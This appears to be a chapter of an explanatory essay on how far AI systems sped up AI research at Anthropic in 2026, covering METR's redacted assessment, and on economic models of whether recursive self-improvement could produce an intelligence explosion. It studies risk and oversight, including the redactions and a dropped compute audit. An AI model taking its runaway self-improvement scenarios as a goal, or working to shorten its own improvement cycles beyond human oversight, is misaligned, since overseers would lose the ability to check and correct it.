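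The comparison overstates the contribution of algorithms, however, because DeepSeek could build on other laboratories' work. Of the 17 improvements that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, the company developed only 5 itself, and he thinks even that share is probably too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. A laboratory can copy methods that its rivals have already tested at great expense, or train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example that the Epoch AI reviewer describes, a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's ability and took only 3 per cent of the compute to train. Neither method helps a laboratory that is already in front, so DeepSeek's example shows only that a laboratory can catch up with less compute.

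Barnett predicted in 2025 that export controls would do little to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival countries, because those countries probably already had enough chips for the experiments. A shortage might also push researchers towards ideas that need less compute. But the experiments are growing, and if the trend continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100 chips to develop. Barnett thinks limits at that level could slow progress. Export controls could also hurt these countries without preventing discoveries, because if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a laboratory that can't train very large models gets less out of each new algorithm than one that can.

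## How far AI sped up AI research at Anthropic in 2026

AI systems already help to make better ones, but it is hard to tell how much this speeds up progress, because extra staff, compute or other factors could also make a company's models improve faster. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes several measures of its own and let outside researchers examine its records in 2026.

### METR's assessment

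The outside researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

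METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result. The team said it would not be surprised if the factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

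Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from one index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It assigns each model an ability level and each benchmark a difficulty level, using the values that best fit the actual scores. Suppose two new models both get nearly everything right on an easy test, but one scores 20 per cent and the other 60 per cent on a hard test. The hard test shows which is more able, and the easy test allows both to be compared with older models that could do nothing harder. Anthropic has its own version, called AECI, which also covers its unreleased models.

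METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. The main estimate implies that they now rise 1.9 times as fast as they did before.

| Analysis | How many times faster than before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index of ability has no natural unit like the metre, so the distance between two models also depends on how the analyst spaces out the difficulty of the tasks. Moving the hardest tasks further apart, for example, makes recent progress look faster. Different assumptions about the spacing give estimates from 1.1, which would mean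 hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading.

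Tuning could distort Anthropic's own trend as well. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR considered this, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in the earlier period. Models trained on tasks resembling the tests will score higher than their general ability warrants. But if Anthropic had always trained its models this way to the same extent, their scores would be too high throughout and would still rise at about the right speed. Tuning explains the acceleration only if Anthropic did more of it after October 2025.

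Anthropic's unreleased models make it less likely that the acceleration was only a temporary jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could support the argument that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in speed. The newer internal models continue the faster trend. They also raised the estimated speed-up to a factor of about 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its latest Haiku model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had studied the question closely, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

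### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could reveal where Anthropic had removed information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

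The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. The benchmark estimate is public, along with the assumptions that make it uncertain. But readers have to take almost entirely on trust METR's judgment that it saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This judgment matters more to the singularity thesis than the speed-up itself. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the team that saw it did not fully agree.

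Readers also have to consider METR's independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

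Anthropic had incentives both to look fast-moving and not to. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public, which might have made it want to look fast-moving, but that its chief executive was also asking the industry to slow down.

### Anthropic's own measures

Three months earlier, Anthropic's public estimate was a little lower. In its August risk report, which Brinsa quotes, the company wrote that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says Anthropic also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks in that report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that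 the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress had become 1.97 times as fast. The public wording was therefore accurate, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the rule requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that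 they had already crossed the threshold. METR's factor of 2 compares the present with an average over nineteen months. If that was a slow period for Anthropic, twice the average would be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

Anthropic also publishes measures of how much of its work AI does. In June, it said Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its newly merged code, Tom's Hardware reported. In August, it described the share only as a "large majority", according to Benzinga. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks was 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points from six months before.

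The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. An engineer who spends an hour explaining a program to Claude and another hour correcting the result may save no time, even though Claude wrote every line.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a more useful measure by estimating the share of research and development that AI leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind these figures, so the figures could have unmeasured biases. Even if they are right, AI-led work alone can't explain a twofold speed-up. If people still lead 74 per cent of the work, adding the other 26 per cent raises the total by a factor of only 1/0.74, or 1.35. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come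 from AI helping with research that people lead. That fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although staff described early signs of such contributions.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in mid-2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what such an increase implies for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

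Researchers also read, discuss results, plan experiments and write. Kwa supposes that coding took half their time before AI and that AI hasn't made the rest any faster. In the simplest economic model of this, called Cobb–Douglas, a researcher's output is

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that coding used to take. With β at one half and other work unchanged, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

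In the model, code can replace other kinds of work to a moderate degree. If code replaced them easily, researchers could run more experiments instead of thinking hard about which to run. If code could not replace them, extra code would soon be useless. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, and Kwa recalculated the result for different values.

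| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simplest model) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes. When code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to have produced eight times as much. When it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. Kwa points out that the differences in time spent and speed-up cancel almost exactly because of a mathematical coincidence that holds only when code output has grown about 7.4-fold.

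These estimates treat a line of new code as equal to a line of old code, which is doubtful. Anthropic itself expects the eightfold figure to overstate the productivity gain. AI may take more lines to do the same job. If it takes 1.83 times as many, Kwa's rough central estimate from an earlier experiment, useful output has grown only 4.4-fold and the researcher's speed-up falls to around 2. People also use AI to make things they would never have bothered to code by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project, and some write more code because it has become fun. Allowing for these doubts, Kwa's best guess is a speed-up of about 2.5 from AI's help with coding alone.

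A researcher who works 2.8 times faster doesn't make the company's research 2.8 times faster, because experiments still need compute. Kwa borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

speed of research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (amount of compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, researchers working 2.8 times faster would make research about 1.8 times faster. Eight times as much code therefore corresponds to less than twice the research speed, and the estimate would be lower if the code were longer or less useful than before. By the same formula, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times faster to double the speed of research.

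Kwa's estimate for researchers would be much less certain if code output kept growing. If output reached 50 times the old level, the simplest model would give a speedup of about 7 times, but Kwa's coincidence would no longer help. The speedup would be about 3.7 times if the elasticity were 0.5 and about 13 times if it were 2. It would also be harder to believe that the extra lines were as useful as the old ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of new code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law.

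### How fast researchers feel

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them work about 12 times faster on average. They voted with emoji, and METR gave the answers little weight.

Developers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with open-source developers, deciding at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

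That result is out of date because the AI systems were much weaker than those of 2026, and Kwa thinks the developers' inexperience with them partly explains it. Later, METR could not run the same kind of trial properly because too many developers preferred to work with AI. Participants in a METR survey reported working about twice as fast with AI, though this was again their own impression. Anthropic describes a newer method in which METR has Claude estimate how long a task would have taken without AI and compares this with the time it actually took. Preliminary results show that newer models save significantly more time than older ones.

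The trial's lesson about people's impressions still applies. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A month later, the median answer in another staff survey was that AI raised output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, which it considers very unlikely.

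By November, Cotra thought that an even larger speed-up was plausible. She starts from METR's finding that overall progress has doubled, and reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must now contribute three. On less extreme assumptions they improve about two to three times as fast as before.
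2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't grown faster than before, researchers' speed has to rise by the square of that figure, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. Cotra's guess for October is about ten times.

Ten is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Cotra's calculation assumes rather than shows that AI caused most of the speed-up. If overall progress had become only 1.4 times as fast, the same reasoning would give a much smaller number.

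### Choosing which experiments to run

The figures for code cover the work of carrying out research, but someone still has to decide what to try. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI contributed mainly to engineering rather than to research judgement. Lambert expected research judgement to be one of the last bottlenecks.

Better judgement would be valuable because it would save compute, which faster programming can't replace. Suppose an AI system chose experiments so well that researchers learned twice as much from the same compute. Research would speed up by about 37 per cent by Greenblatt's formula, even if researchers worked no faster. But judgement is harder to test than programming, because a large experiment can be expensive and it may take months to learn whether it was a good choice.

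Good judgement can be less necessary when experiments are quick to program. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Trying more ideas takes more compute, which makes it harder to tell what caused the speed-up.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. This is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagree on the figure. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible.

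Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that this leaves out the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them twice as much compute. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would then account for 55 per cent of the combined gain and compute for 45 per cent. If AI is credited with only 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent, it accounts for 44 per cent of the whole speed-up.

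Tadepalli's figure depends on whether Anthropic can get more compute without paying much more for each extra unit. If the price rises steeply or moving chips away from customers is costly, the company will add less compute and AI's share will be larger. Staff comments partly support him, since one researcher described being limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code.

The choice between the two shares changes what "twice as fast" means. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives these results for METR's central figure and the two others that would not have surprised it:

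| Overall pace compared with before | AI's own effect if it caused 80% of the increase | AI's own effect if it caused 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |

AI alone doubles the pace in only one of the six combinations. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast as before with AI itself speeding up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

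Better measurements may not soon settle how much AI sped up research at Anthropic, because the strongest models now get nearly everything right on many tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve.

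Tadepalli and METR could also both be right, in a sense. If Anthropic bought extra compute because AI had made researchers more productive, then AI also indirectly caused the part of the speed-up that came from that compute. But self-sustaining acceleration has to work with a fixed amount of hardware, so only the part that did not need the extra compute is evidence for it.

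## Models of whether self-improvement sustains itself

Economists have tried to work out whether AI systems would keep speeding up their own improvement if their hardware stayed fixed, mostly by adapting a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. No AI company has run the experiment. The economists' answers range from a feedback loop that may already be strong enough to sustain itself to one that is ten times too weak. Much of the disagreement comes from a few numbers that AI companies don't publish.

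### The condition for runaway growth

Jones's equation is

rate of progress = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Applied to AI, the symbols have these meanings:

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, here the amount of AI work that a company gets from each unit of compute. The rate of progress is the amount by which *A* rises in a year.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
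- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, some of them duplicate each other's work, and twice as many make progress only 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as fast.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

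If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as efficiency (*A*) rises. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. A company can keep growth steady only by hiring more researchers, as chip makers did for decades. If λ is 1, the final version of Bloom and colleagues' study gives a β of 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the American economy.

AI can increase *L* without any hiring. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, *C*. When efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

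growth rate of *A* = δ × (*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(−β) = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

*A* is the only variable on the right-hand side, so the outcome depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with *A*, which produces runaway progress. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows.

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.25, that factor is 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the one before. If β is instead 1.25, the growth rate falls to 71 per cent of its previous value with each doubling, and the next doubling takes 41 per cent longer.

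| Doubling | Months needed if β = 0.25 | Months needed if β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 48 |
| All further doublings included | 41 in total | no limit |

AI does all the research in both columns, so full automation is not enough for an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but with a β of 1.25 they would improve more and more slowly. A low λ would have the same effect. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions, which is a reason to expect a low λ.

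The condition λ > β concerns the quantity of AI labour, not its quality. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. The condition also covers only software. *Three types of intelligence explosion* adds two slower feedback loops, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which it expands chip production. Either could speed up progress even if the software loop failed.

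### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic and so ends in a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that the singularity results from the equation's specific form, not from feedback itself.

If researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number, the rate of progress is proportional to *A* × log *A*. *A* then eventually grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Kurzweil claimed this kind of growth, a double exponential, for computing. Ord later found that Kurzweil had preferred this form in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

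This exception is narrow, since a rate proportional to *A*^1.001 already produces a singularity. A much wider exception appears once the equations include the time each improvement takes. In a smooth equation, each improvement starts contributing to the next immediately, but in practice a company has to train a model before the model can help build its successor. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time.

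Suppose the rate of progress is *A*² per year and *A* starts at 1. If progress is continuous, *A* reaches infinity after one year. If the gains instead arrive once a year, each adding *A*² to *A*, the yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This sequence also grows faster than any exponential, but *A* is finite at any given date because only finitely many steps have occurred, each adding a finite amount.

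A singularity therefore needs infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. Halving the length of every cycle is quick enough, as it is for doubling times, but cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … years shrink too slowly. The size of each gain matters little, because adding 1 to *A* each cycle produces a singularity if the cycles shrink quickly enough, and even multiplying *A* by 2^*A* each cycle does not if they shrink too slowly.

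Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop in 1985 that would meet this condition. If AI researchers ran on the chips they were improving, each doubling of chip speed would make them work twice as fast, so successive doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. But even researchers who think much faster can't build a new chip factory in a week.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the current method of printing chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI agent can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects these improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

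Ord thinks a plausible explosion would go through several phases. Suppose each cycle of improvement makes AI 50 per cent more efficient. With one cycle a year, growth is an ordinary exponential. As automation shortens the cycle, growth accelerates. If the cycle can't get shorter than a month, growth settles at about 130-fold a year (1.5 multiplied by itself 12 times) until AI approaches some limit and levels off. The acceleration is temporary, but its effects could still be enormous. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

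His analysis also implies that an explosion would be harder to recognise. If AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, continuing that pattern forever would not produce a singularity, even though it might look as if one were approaching. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the loop, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm one nor rule it out without assumptions about what comes later.

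The apparent rate of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad supported his sceptical argument partly by observing that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in chess. Those gains are linear in Elo ratings, but Ord notes that Elo is a logarithmic scale. The same gains are exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon has a different problem, because it would rise to infinity if an AI agent merely became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

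### Can extra researchers make up for missing compute?

In Jones's equation, research needs only labour. AI researchers also need compute for experiments, and if compute stays fixed while their number multiplies, each has less to work with. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace *L* with research effort, which combines labour with research compute, *K*:

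effort = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the formula simplifies to

1/effort = ½ × 1/*K* + ½ × 1/*L*

One unit each of compute and labour gives an effort of 1. With compute unchanged, ten times the labour raises effort to 1.8, and a thousand times the labour raises it to just under 2. Adding more researchers cannot raise it past 2, because experiments are the bottleneck.

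The condition for runaway growth depends on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effect of adding researchers without compute | Condition for runaway growth |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Effort rises without limit, eventually in proportion to labour | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | Effort rises without limit but less than in proportion | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| σ below 1 | Effort approaches a ceiling | β < 0, so ideas would have to get easier to find |

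The middle row can make a large difference even when growth still runs away. Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research, which Kwa used in his estimates for Anthropic, has σ = 1 and γ = 0.45. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.25, the condition holds, since 0.55 × 0.75 is about 0.41, which is above β. But if the first doubling takes 12 months, all the doublings together take more than nine years instead of 41 months.

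Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much compute and staff OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If companies can easily replace people with compute, they should respond by using much more compute per employee. The estimate of σ is the percentage increase in compute per employee for each 1 per cent rise in the relative cost of staff. It was 2.58, which would make runaway growth possible.

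In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced a company's total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. They did this because improving the largest models, which have grown enormously, may require experiments of nearly the same size. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

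Both results come from the same spending figures, which show companies putting a growing share of their research money into compute. If they were buying computing operations, the price was falling, and they were switching to the cheaper input. But if the input that matters is large experiments, its price was rising faster than wages, and companies spent more on it because they couldn't do without it.

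The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, and the staff figures include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version's estimate changed more than it should have when they added the size of training runs to the calculation.

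AI could also ease this bottleneck without more compute. If researchers can predict how an idea will work in a large model from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment would need. If this ability stayed fixed, the conditions in the table would not change, but AI systems that kept getting better at it would effectively increase the supply of experiments.

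### The 15 per cent threshold

Whitfill and Wu later joined Tom Cunningham of METR and six other economists in a broader study, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They multiply the strengths of three links in the loop, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. This method doesn't require knowing exactly how compute and labour combine.

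1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. In the form their equation needs, the strength of this link is 6.5.
2. More capable AI increases research effort. The strength of this link, *x*, is the percentage increase in effort from one extra point on the index, written as a decimal.
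3. More research effort improves algorithms. In Jones's notation the strength of this link is λ/β.

The third link can be estimated from past growth. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, *L*^λ must be growing exactly as fast as *A*^β, because otherwise the growth rate would change. Hence λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, and

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

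Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency tripled each year, and they assume that research effort also tripled, since both staff and experimental compute grew at about that rate. The ratio is therefore 1. The condition becomes

6.5 × *x* × 1 > 1, so *x* > 0.15

For self-improvement to sustain itself, a one-point gain in capability must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

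The actual gain was probably smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

Each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points. At the threshold, those points double research effort, which is just enough to keep the pace of improvement steady. At 9 per cent a point, they raise research effort by only about 48 per cent, which is too little to maintain that pace. The loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

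Nine per cent may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. The figure also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

But 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 17 per cent and the next eight had multiplied it by 3.4, the total increase would still be fourfold, but the loop would by now have reached the threshold. In one sign of such a change, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

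In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee that progress kept accelerating. AI may improve some algorithms much faster than others. For instance, software that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts". They also think AI could accelerate at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code and proving theorems, without a similar acceleration in the rest of the economy.

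### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

Ramez Naam, who had earlier argued that the difficulty of designing minds would prevent an explosion, uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He concludes that the loop "would need to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself", but the 15 and 9 per cent figures imply a factor of only 1.8.

If the loop is five to ten times too weak and the other two links keep the same strength, each extra point of capability raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. Over 16 points, AI would have increased research effort by about 30 to 60 per cent, not fourfold. The disagreement is therefore about how much AI has helped research so far.

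Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate this, which gives much lower values than the staff survey. A company that spends its research budget well keeps buying each input until an extra dollar on any of them would bring the same benefit. If a tenth of the budget goes on running AI researchers, then 1 per cent more of them adds about 0.1 per cent to research effort. Older data suggest that a one-point better model is as useful as roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old one, so it would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. This is the range that Naam's conclusion requires, which suggests that his larger gap comes from this kind of calculation rather than from the fourfold survey figure.

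The survey probably exaggerates AI's contribution, so Naam's range is a reasonable correction. But his range depends on a share of spending that no company has published and that seems to be rising quickly. If half the research budget went on running AI researchers, the same calculation would give 7.5 to 15 per cent, which just reaches the threshold. The method also fails if companies are slow to adopt a useful tool, because their spending then understates its value.

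Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. He wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That doubling doesn't refute his main conclusion, because Anthropic's staff and compute were growing too.

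### Efficiency and capability

Jones's equation counts research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

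Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do at first. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become a bottleneck, while if only capability improves, the same fixed compute is spread over more tasks and the amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

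He measures each by its returns, meaning the number of doublings that one doubling of total past research brings. Returns above 1 are enough to keep progress accelerating. For efficiency this is the same ratio as λ/β:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

These are continuously compounded rates. In ordinary terms, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold.

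For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuously compounded rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute, which would stay fixed in a software explosion. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The share of work that only people can do then shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 a year.

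People can concentrate on whatever work is left, so a smaller human-only share raises the limit on total research. How much it does so depends on σ, which here measures how easily one research task can replace another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, halving the human-only share makes the limit about six times as high. The returns are

capability returns = 1.16 / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only just above it. If efficiency returns were about 6 per cent lower, the model would not produce an explosion.

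Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from the plausible range for every input.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both improve fast enough, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations, because it needs both efficiency and capability to pass in the same one. Efficiency passed in 56 per cent and capability in 85 per cent. For efficiency, 95 per cent of the results fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and for capability, between 0.60 and 8.22. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is how often an explosion occurs when he draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and not the probability of one.

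The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it excludes the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second result. Including that compute would probably lower the 49 per cent. The figure could also be too low, because the model would treat AI that was much better than any person at choosing research directions only as more efficient. The model never reaches full automation, so it can't show what would happen after that.

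Another weakness of the estimate for capability is its assumption that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Some short tasks, such as deciding which of two expensive experiments to run, may remain hard to automate long after AI can write large programs.

### Which measurement would settle most?

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. When the simulations were divided into fifths by efficiency growth, an explosion happened in none of the slowest fifth and 85 per cent of the fastest.

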